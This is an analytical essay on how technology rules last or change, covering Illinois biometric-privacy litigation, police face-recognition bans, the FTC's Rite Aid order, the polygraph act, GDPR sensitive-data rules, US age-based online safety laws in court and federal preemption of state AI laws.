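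In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing harm beyond a violation of their rights. The act lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and for more than a century Illinois courts had read that word to include anyone whose legal rights were violated. The justices also noted that private lawsuits were the act's only means of enforcement. If people had to wait until someone stole their fingerprints, they could sue only after the damage was irreversible.

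The ruling made performance evidence irrelevant. Six Flags could not have won by proving that its scanners never made a mistake or that no data had leaked. However, a company can owe money for a paperwork failure that caused no practical harm, so many businesses considered the act over-inclusive.

Lawsuits under the act multiplied. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for faces in users' photographs. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the case. The judge set damages at $228 million but later withdrew the figure because damages under the act are discretionary. The parties then settled for $75 million.

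The effect of a biometric law depended heavily on who could sue. Texas's 2009 law covers the same kinds of data and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general filed a case until 2022, when Texas sued Meta, which settled two years later for $1.4 billion. Because the law went unenforced, its categorical rule had little effect for the first 13 years.

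### Damages for every scan

Under the Illinois act, a company can owe $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or the amount of the actual harm if that is greater. The legislators did not specify what counted as one violation when a person scanned the same finger every day.

The fast-food chain White Castle required its workers to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use company computers. In 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, according to Wolak and Martinez in *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. The majority thought the system collected a fingerprint each time because it had to compare the new scan with the stored one. The dissenters answered that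 a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, and warned that workers would gain by waiting to sue while the damages grew.

The majority knew how large the damages could be and asked legislators to reconsider them. Some legislators had been proposing amendments for years, including a safe harbour and limits on damages (Nixon Peabody, *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection*, 2023). In 2016 one of the act's original sponsors had proposed exempting scans of uploaded photographs, but dropped the idea after privacy groups objected. The prospect of a hamburger chain owing $17 billion in damages led the legislature to amend the act, which it did less than a year and a half after the ruling (McGuireWoods, *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses*, 2026).

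Since August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method has committed one violation, for which the person can recover once. The same limit applies when a company repeatedly sends the data to the same recipient.

Suppose a warehouse worker clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for three years, for a total of 1,500 scans. The employer never asked for a release and sent each scan to an outside contractor for checking.

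| Claim | Maximum before the amendment | Maximum after |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent collection | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| Reckless collection | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| Negligent collection and disclosure | $3 million | $2,000 |
| Reckless collection and disclosure | $15 million | $10,000 |

The amendment cut the maximum damages for a person scanned 1,500 times by a factor of 1,500, but did not change the maximum for a customer whom a shop scanned once. It therefore helped employers with time clocks much more than it helped companies with millions of users. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, close to the $9.5 million it would owe if each of its 9,500 workers received $1,000.

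### Clay v. Union Pacific

Legislators did not say whether the new limit applied to lawsuits already filed. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, had sued the Union Pacific railway over about 1,500 fingerprint scans, so his claim was worth $5,000 if the limit applied and $7.5 million if it did not (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026, *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies filed a brief asking for the lower figure.

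On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, ruled for the companies. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies generally applies to pending cases, while a change to people's rights and duties does not. The legislature had rewritten the act's section on damages and left its section on companies' duties alone. The judges therefore concluded that the amendment "simply changed the statutory award of damages" and applied to pending cases, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

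The decision is a federal court's prediction of state law. Several Illinois state courts had ruled the other way, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. The amendment also doesn't limit damages for every kind of violation. Duffy and colleagues list claims it doesn't expressly cover, including those for profiting from data, storing it carelessly and failing to publish a policy on deleting it.

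Lawyers still file BIPA cases often, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The largest case concerns the software that groups faces in Apple's Photos app. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts the possible damages at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. In September 2026 a judge refused to end the case, holding that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counted as Apple's, but one of the three groups of plaintiffs lost its status as a class (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

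In 18 years Illinois has not removed any type of data from the act or relaxed the duty to ask first, except to allow electronic signatures. Of the five fates, the act has met only narrowing, and only its penalties were narrowed. As with saccharin, legislators eased the most painful consequence of a rule and left the rule alone. It is unclear whether the smaller penalty is still large enough to make a suit worth a lawyer's time. Maatman and colleagues expect that it may reduce new filings. Since private suits are the only enforcement, a steep fall would push the act toward the position Texas was in before 2022.

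### Two arguments about police face recognition

Police use face recognition mainly to identify people in photographs. Software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs, and returns the closest matches. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) gave two reasons to ban police use of the technology.

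One argument against face recognition is that the software makes mistakes, especially with women and people of colour. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. They held him for almost 30 hours.

The other is that the technology would threaten freedom even if it never made a mistake. A government that can identify every face at a protest can discourage people from going. After his release, Williams said that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want police at his daughters' door because somebody had recorded them at a demonstration.

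Evidence that face recognition makes mistakes can be disputed with other evidence about its accuracy. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in *Banning Police Use of Facial Recognition Would Undercut Public Safety* (2018) that the ACLU had accepted any match the software rated at 80 percent confidence, while Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work. Amazon said the errors would vanish at that setting. ITIF also argued that the software should be compared with human witnesses and officers, who make mistakes too. Anyone who justifies a ban by the 28 false matches has to defend it again with each new version of the software.

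When Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition in 2020, officials cited both the technology's errors and the right to anonymity in public. At the time, the technology lawyer Evan Brown advised in *How Portland has not demonstrated long-term commitment to a ban* that they lead with the right, because the argument from errors will expire and "the rationale will be a liability". Hartzog later took this approach in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, calling for prohibition because face recognition destroys obscurity, the practical difficulty of finding out who a stranger is.

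But the argument that stays valid longest may not win the most votes. Officials understand a wrongful arrest more easily than a loss of obscurity, and few would refuse a tool that catches murderers because of what a future government might do with it. Campaigners who stop arguing from the technology's errors may have a better justification for a ban but fail to get it passed.

### How accurate the software became

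The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software since the 1990s. Its early tests checked whether the software could match two photographs of the same person, at a setting where it wrongly matched one in every thousand pairs of strangers. Later tests measured how often the software failed to find a person in a database of millions. The figures are for the leading software of the time.

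| Year | Task | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Match two photographs of one person | 79% |
| 2002 | Match two photographs of one person | 20% |
| 2010 | Match two photographs of one person | 0.3% |
| 2014 | Find a person in a large database | 4% |
| 2018 | Find a person in a large database | 0.2% |
| 2025 | Find a person in a large database | 0.07% |

The failure rate of face recognition halved about every two years from 1993 to 2010, and about every year from 2014 to 2018. Progress has since slowed, perhaps because the remaining failures involve aged faces, injuries and bad photographs. A legislator who opposed the technology in 2014 because of its average accuracy, but would have accepted a 1 percent failure rate, would have lost that argument within about two years.

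Average accuracy figures can hide false matches, the errors that matter most in a criminal case. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When comparing pairs of photographs, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A few showed almost no difference between groups when searching a database, so the gap is not inherent in the technology.

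However, police do not always buy the best software or set it carefully. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police there used to search custody photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the program still suggested a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people, years after other companies had nearly closed the gap. Security footage is also much worse than the photographs in NIST's main tests, and officers can treat a weak match as proof. Reporters had documented at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States by early 2025. The argument from errors has therefore lasted longer than one would expect from the laboratory results, but it now supports better purchasing and training as much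 as it supports a ban.

### What became of the bans

San Francisco passed the first big-city ban on face recognition in May 2019. By August 2020, Selinger and Hartzog had listed a dozen more cities with bans, most of them in California and Massachusetts. California, Oregon and New Hampshire also barred police from using the technology with body cameras. Most of the listed cities kept their bans through 2025, but several of the broader or more closely contested restrictions did not last.

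- **San Francisco** had to amend its ban within months, because it had accidentally made it illegal for city staff to use phones that unlock with a face. Police there, and in Austin, Texas, later asked officers in other places to run searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation in 2024.

- **California** had limited its body-camera ban to three years. It expired at the start of 2023, and legislators did not renew it. Expiry isn't one of the five fates, but the effect was the same as repeal.

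- **Vermont** banned nearly all police use in 2020 and made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation in 2021.

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the city council voted four to two to let officers request searches in cases of violent crime. Politico reported that of the first 15 searches, nine found nobody and three of the six matches were wrong, and that 14 of the people police were looking for were Black. The technology's poor performance had not kept the ban in place, and it did not bring the ban back. Even the looser rule was not followed in practice. In 2025 the Washington Post found that a private network of cameras had been scanning passers-by and sending live alerts to officers for about two years, and the police chief suspended the alerts.

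Virginia's near-ban on local police use of face recognition lasted a year. From July 2021 police needed specific authorisation from the legislature, which granted it the following spring. Since July 2022 they have been able to use the software for a list of purposes if it finds the right person at least 98 percent of the time in NIST's tests, with minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex.

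A fixed threshold is less strict than it looks, because the best software had reached 99.8 percent four years earlier and the threshold doesn't rise as the technology improves. The score also measures the less dangerous error, which is missing someone who is in the database. Software that scores 98 percent misses two of every 100 such people, but that score alone doesn't show how often the software suggests an innocent person when the culprit's photograph isn't there.

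Virginia's legislators answered the objection about errors with a performance test that any good product could pass. They answered the objection about surveillance with flat prohibitions, including one that bars police from using the software to track a person through public places in real time. This fits the idea that the argument behind a restriction affects how the restriction changes. However, Virginia is only one state, and few local police departments there had the equipment for real-time tracking anyway.

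Selection effects also complicate the cities' record. Cambridge and Northampton, in Massachusetts, have few murders and many voters who distrust surveillance, so their bans never faced the pressure over violent crime that the New Orleans ban did. Maine may be a better comparison. Its 2021 law forbids most government use but lets police ask for searches in serious cases, and it has outlasted Virginia's near-ban, probably because its exceptions gave police less to complain about.

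The council or legislature that passed each of these restrictions later changed it, often within two years, without needing a court. Congress took much longer to act on the Delaney Clause. No agency procedure protects a city ban, and police who oppose it can appeal directly to the council that passed it.

### Rite Aid

Federal regulators have restricted face recognition without a ban to enforce. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it in hundreds of shops to spot people its staff suspected of theft. According to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) December 2023 complaint, the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had stored blurry pictures and had hardly trained its staff. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In one five-day period the system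 sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops across the country, all supposedly about the same person.

In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test weighs risks against benefits and doesn't refer to any particular technology. Using it, the FTC got Rite Aid to agree to stop using face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

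The Rite Aid case ended in a categorical ban that applied to one company and was justified by the facts of that case. The ban set no rule for other retailers except to perform better than Rite Aid. A chain with good photographs, careful tests and trained guards could read the complaint as a list of improvements. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote in a separate statement that some technologies should perhaps never be used, and urged legislators to write such protections into law.

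A case involving an accurate system illustrates Bedoya's concern. In November 2022, guards at Radio City Music Hall in New York turned away Kelly Conlon, who was there with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. The owner was using face recognition to exclude lawyers from firms that were suing it, and she worked for one of those firms. The system had identified her correctly, so the main complaint against Rite Aid would not have helped her.

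The FTC's method is durable in that it needs no new statute and cannot become outdated, but each order binds only the company that signs it. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years left on its ban.

### The lie detector

Rules justified by arguments about accuracy can last, as the US limit on lie detectors has. In the 1980s American employers gave perhaps two million polygraph tests a year, many of them to job applicants. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found little research support for using it to screen workers. Unions and civil liberties groups also objected to the intrusion.

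The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie-detector test. It exempts governments, some security firms and drug companies. An employer investigating a specific theft may also test a worker it has reasonable grounds to suspect, so the act involves some case-by-case assessment. In 38 years Congress has neither repealed the ban nor allowed most private employers to screen routinely.

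The performance argument against the polygraph lasted because the test hardly improved. In 2003 a National Academies panel considered a hypothetical agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, or 200 for each spy caught. The formula for how long a performance argument lasts includes the time taken to halve the error rate, which for the polygraph was close to infinite.

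Politics also helped. Congress let the government keep its own polygraphs, so the most powerful customer did not oppose the act. Private employers could switch to written honesty tests, which the act doesn't cover, much as manufacturers could switch to BPS when they gave up BPA.

In the 1988 act, Congress also defined lie detectors by their purpose, as polygraphs, voice-stress analysers or similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. That wording may cover software that didn't exist at the time. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant's lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS proceed under a Massachusetts law with a similar ban, over a video interview that allegedly used AI to assess integrity. If such software became reliable, it would test whether the act's ban rests only on doubts about accuracy or also on a belief that employers should not probe their workers' minds.

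### Sensitive data as a category

Like the Illinois act, European Union law treats some data as special because of what they are, but on a much larger scale. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, health data, data about a person's sex life, and biometric data used to identify someone. It lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent.

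Sweden's data protection authority enforced the prohibition in 2019, when it fined a school board for using face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The decision did not depend on the system's accuracy. The pupils' families had agreed to its use, but the authority held that their consent was not valid because a school has too much power over its pupils.

The category is also old. In 1981, a Council of Europe treaty gave special protection to a similar list, and an EU directive followed in 1995. The GDPR added genetic and biometric data. Over more than 40 years, European lawmakers have mostly made the list longer.

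The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks it is a mistake to give special protection to categories of sensitive data. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that lawmakers choose the categories without any consistent theory. The European list, for example, includes union membership but not a person's finances. His stronger objection is that software can infer health, religion or sexual orientation from shopping, location and reading habits. If the law counts data that allow such inferences as sensitive, it covers nearly all personal data. If it doesn't, a company can avoid the rule by collecting the harmless-looking data and drawing the inference itself. Solove would regulate data according to the harm and risk of using them.

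In 2022 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish the name of their spouse or partner. The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR applied because the two names together can reveal the official's sexual orientation. On that reading, the article's prohibition covers many ordinary records, including guest lists and dinner orders. Regulators can't enforce a rule that broad everywhere, so much of it can go unenforced as the category expands.

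Solove's critique has less force against the Illinois act. The act covers a scan of face geometry because of how a company made it, so nobody has to ask what the scan might reveal. The scan also identifies the person permanently, whatever the company intends to do with it. Paul Ohm, who defended categories of sensitive information in 2015, thought lawmakers should define them by whether the data can lead to serious harm. His approach keeps the categories but brings them closer to Solove's concern with harm.

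The more practical objection to a rule based on harm is that somebody has to prove what a particular use of data did or was likely to do, usually with evidence that only the company has. Alexander Rosenbach could not have shown any harm from a stored thumbprint. Solove accepts that it is harder to assess harm than to check whether data is on a list, but considers the difficulty unavoidable. People who care most about whether a rule lasts have some reason to prefer the list, even if it is cruder. However, a list does not protect them from a company that infers their illnesses from their groceries.

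In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two new exceptions to Article 9. One would let a company verify a person's identity with biometric data that stay under that person's sole control, for instance on a phone. The other would cover sensitive data that end up in an AI system or its training material despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A leaked earlier draft would also have limited the article to data that directly reveal something sensitive, which would have excluded most inferences. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

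The phone exception is itself categorical, because it depends on who holds the data. The AI exception would depend on whether a developer had taken appropriate measures to find and remove sensitive data, so it would add a duty of care to a prohibition. Developers who wanted to use it would have to defend the quality of their filters, and regulators would have to judge each system separately.

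## Rules for minors: constitutional challenge and political shelter

A law can also define a protected class by age. The main American example, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, has kept the same age limit for 28 years. Laws that limit what children can see, or where they can open accounts, have fared much worse in court, because American judges are more suspicious of restrictions on speech than of almost any other regulation.

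### The line at thirteen

The 1998 act requires a website to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children, and to other sites whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. A site needs consent however carefully it handles children's data. The FTC writes the detailed rules, and in 2013 it extended them to photographs, location and tracking cookies without Congress having to amend the act.

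In October 1998 Congress also passed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that was harmful to them unless the sites checked ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. Judges blocked the act before it took effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court left the block in place, by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work worse than age checks. The government lost its last appeal in 2009 without having enforced the act.

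The same Congress passed both age-based rules, but the one governing data lasted while the one governing speech never took effect. The comparison is imperfect because the speech law carried criminal penalties and required juries to apply local community standards.

The privacy act has also had few determined opponents. Early proposals would have protected older teenagers too, but Congress settled on covering only children under 13 after companies and civil liberties groups objected. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges cited a 2023 estimate that six platforms together earned $11 billion from advertising to American children, only $2 billion of it from those aged 12 and under. Raising the limit to 18 would bring more than five times as much revenue under the rule. COPPA 2.0, a bill to protect teenagers up to 16, has stalled in Congress for years.

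The study attributed about $800 million of that $2 billion to Instagram, which doesn't accept users under 13. Children get around the limit by entering a false date of birth, often with a parent's help. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed American parents and found that more than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account. Most of these parents knew when the child joined, and most of those who knew helped set up the account.

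The law also discourages companies from finding out users' ages. A general site has duties only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, so asking for a birthday and accepting the answer is safer than investigating. Claiming ignorance does not always work. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million to settle a case in which the FTC and New York's attorney general showed that it had promoted itself to toy makers as a top destination for children while assuring an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. But the FTC brought only a few dozen cases in the act's first 25 years. The act has not been struck down, repealed, postponed or narrowed, and has come closest to failing through lack of enforcement.

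### How judges test an age limit

When somebody challenges a law under the First Amendment, judges decide how closely to examine it. A law that doesn't affect speech needs only a rational basis, which nearly every law has. If a law burdens speech without regard to its subject, judges apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that treats speech differently because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, in which the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do.

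Strict scrutiny takes away much of the advantage of a bright-line rule. A legislature may write a flat rule so that nobody has to weigh harms case by case, but the state must still produce evidence of harm in court and show that milder measures would fail. The EPA lost its asbestos ban under a similar requirement to choose the "least burdensome" option.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that requires websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. More than twenty other states had similar laws. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material and adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on adults was incidental. Texas therefore did not have to show that filters would work less well than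 age checks, which the federal government had failed to show when defending its own law in 2004. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, as the Court had then.

### Age limits for social media

Children have much stronger rights to the ordinary conversation on social media than to pornography, so the Texas ruling doesn't settle whether states can restrict their accounts. A 2023 Ohio law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can join. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, TikTok and Google, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

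Judges Clay and Ritz both applied strict scrutiny, but Clay thought the law passed and Ritz thought it failed. Judge Batchelder, who cast the deciding vote, doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test and did not decide whether the law would pass it. She found that NetChoice had not met the burden of a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its uses, not just the one that affects the person suing.

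The Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A challenger must set out everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. If a law covers 100 websites and NetChoice proves that it violates the rights of eight famous ones, a judge still can't decide whether those violations are substantial without knowing how the law applies to the other 92.

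Ohio's law exempts sites where people only comment on news from established outlets, and it lists subject matter, music and child celebrities among the signs that a site attracts children. Clay held that these provisions made the law depend on content, which triggered strict scrutiny. Exceptions helped rules on chemicals and biometric data survive by removing likely opponents, but in a speech case an exception for a sympathetic group can expose the whole rule to strict scrutiny. Florida's law instead bars children under 14 from platforms that it defines by their features and by the hours children spend on them. In November 2025, appeals judges treated that law as content-neutral and let the state enforce it for the time being.

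The evidence of harm mattered too, even though the age limit is categorical. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the supporting studies showed little more than a weak correlation. Clay found Ohio's evidence on depression, body image and sexual predators stronger, but conceded that much of it also shows only correlation. New research could therefore weaken the state's defence. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) called the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice. In *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*, So (2026) reported that NetChoice was planning to appeal.

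In October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit lifted the block on Georgia's similar law for the reason that had persuaded Batchelder. It found that NetChoice had not listed all of its own members that the law covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The trial judge had also found the law's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague. The appeals judges set that finding aside without deciding whether it was correct, because NetChoice had never argued it. The same court lifted the block on Florida's law that month (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*).

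In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that makes app stores get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. But in late August an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee social media law that requires parental consent up to age 18, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). NetChoice had also won against laws in Arkansas and Louisiana (Butler Eagle's *Court orders Ohio restrictions on children's use of social media restored* (2026)).

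### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which legislators passed unanimously in 2022, combines categorical bans with required risk assessments. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Companies must estimate their users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also assess in writing the risks that each service poses to children and plan how to reduce them. The act bans some uses of children's data and some manipulative designs, known as dark patterns.

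NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and the risk-assessment requirement fared worst in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked, because it would make companies give an opinion on whether children might encounter harmful material on their sites and then act on that opinion. The judges thought the state was making companies police lawful speech on its behalf.

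In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same judges lifted the block on the age-estimation rule, and on the act as a whole, because NetChoice had again not shown the full range of what the law covers. They kept the limits on data use and dark patterns blocked as too vague. Those provisions forbid practices that are materially detrimental to a child's health or well-being, and a company can't easily tell in advance which practices would be detrimental to a lonely 17-year-old or a confident 9-year-old.

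Lawyers on both sides have called this split ruling a victory. Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the state, stresses in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the judges twice threw out most of the injunction. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the code might go unenforced for some time, because the state had agreed to hold off on enforcement during an earlier round of the case.

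| Rule | What it requires | Level of scrutiny | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, pornography sites | Proof that visitors are adults | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Ohio, social media | Parent's consent under 16 | Strict, in the view of two judges of three | Upheld; NetChoice planned to appeal |
| Georgia, social media | Parent's consent under 16 | Not decided | Injunction reversed |
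| California, risk assessments | Study of risks to children and a plan to reduce them | Strict | Blocked |
| California, age estimation | Estimate of users' ages | Not decided | Injunction lifted |
| California, data use and dark patterns | No practices that harm children | Not reached, because too vague | Blocked |

The table appears to support the claim that categorical rules last longer. The age thresholds still stand, while the two kinds of provision that require a judgment about harm do not. The vagueness ruling is evidence for the claim, and it resembles the ruling that struck down Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed clause.

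The rest of the pattern has more to do with speech and procedure than with the form of the laws. Clay quoted a 2025 opinion in which a judge counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged, nearly all of which courts had blocked. Many of those laws also set age limits. The laws had the same form in late 2026, but by then the Supreme Court had made facial challenges harder and had approved age checks for pornography. The risk assessments failed in court because they concerned content. Companies in many states already assess how they handle personal data, and Britain, which has no First Amendment, has had a children's design code with assessments since 2020.

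The age limits may also be less secure than they look. In the Georgia case, the judges found only that NetChoice had brought too little evidence, not that the law was constitutional. A single platform could still challenge the law as it applies to that platform, or NetChoice could return with more evidence.

### The bill that Congress keeps almost passing

Lobbying has blocked a federal duty of care, as judges blocked California's risk assessments. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable care, in designing their features, to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote on it.

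Opponents with different concerns can each fear the worst interpretation of an open-ended duty. Platforms expect to pay for harms they did not cause. Civil liberties groups expect officials to treat lawful posts about gender or abortion as harmful and to press platforms to remove them. A bill with a precise list of banned features would have left less room for these fears, but it would also have given platforms specific bans to oppose.

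In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, only eleven votes more than the fast-track procedure required. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that platforms would need "reasonable policies" on threats, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol, but would have no duty of care. A company could comply by writing and following a policy, even if children still came to harm. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that the bill would shield companies that parents are already suing. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that states could still pass stricter laws, including duties of care. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026), the bill's Senate critics declared it "dead" in their chamber.

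In August a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act with its duty of care intact. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that on the same day a more categorical bill, which would require pornography sites to check ages, failed to advance because too few senators were present after a 15–13 vote. The Supreme Court had upheld that kind of rule a year earlier. COPPA 2.0, which would move a bright-line age limit, has also failed to become law on its own. Any of these bills that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

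Bills like these, which were not enacted, don't appear in counts of how long laws last. If duties of care are harder to enact, the few that pass have unusually strong support, so a comparison of survival rates would overstate how durable such duties are in general.

### Child safety as a bargaining counter

Because protecting children is popular, the Kids Online Safety Act has become useful to people who want federal law to displace state AI laws. Technology companies have sought this displacement, which is called preemption. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. Child-safety groups had opposed the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had turned against a compromise version because Congress had not yet passed protections to replace the state laws.

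A year later Blackburn was leading talks on a trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a three-year block on state AI regulation in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people. Blackburn's office described a narrower deal, in which federal law would displace only state AI laws on the same subjects, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. ITIF, which favours preemption, objected that pairing the issues could sabotage the debate on each.

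The trade implies that a duty of care is worth giving the industry something it wants badly. It would also attach the duty to a measure that many of the duty's supporters oppose. In the chemicals case, the Delaney Clause gave environmental groups bargaining power because it was already law. Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act lack that advantage, since nothing happens to the platforms if the talks fail.

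### The exemption in the preemption order

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose laws officials considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

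That exemption is narrower than many accounts suggest. It limits what the advisers could propose to Congress, and it doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The order also couldn't cancel any state law by itself. But officials have mostly behaved as if the exemption were general, and their March 2026 recommendations to Congress again left states the power to protect children. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered onerous. States have therefore had to judge what is safe by looking at which bills the White House attacks.

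In March 2026 the Tennessee state senator Ken Yager, a Republican, presented SB 2171 as a bill to protect children. It regulated both companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, and frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, Yager backed an amendment that removed the frontier-model part and kept the chatbot part, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Legislators in other states also concluded that chatbot rules were more likely to survive federal opposition, and concentrated on those.

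A similar bill in Utah failed despite its child-safety section. HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were foreseeably accessible to minors would also have had to publish a child protection plan. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

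In both states the White House objected to rules for frontier models and left child protection alone only where legislators had separated the two. A rule's subject therefore gave it shelter, and its form seems to have mattered little. A flat ban on romantic chatbots for minors and a duty to design chatbots carefully would both fall within the exemption, while a categorical reporting deadline for frontier developers would not. A House bill on frontier models would also spare state rules that protect minors.

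Political shelter doesn't protect a law in court. The Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* points out that a Florida proposal to require parental consent for companion chatbots could conflict with the 1998 privacy act, which already sets federal standards for children under 13. Chatbots also produce speech, so courts will probably face the same questions that divided the judges in Ohio.

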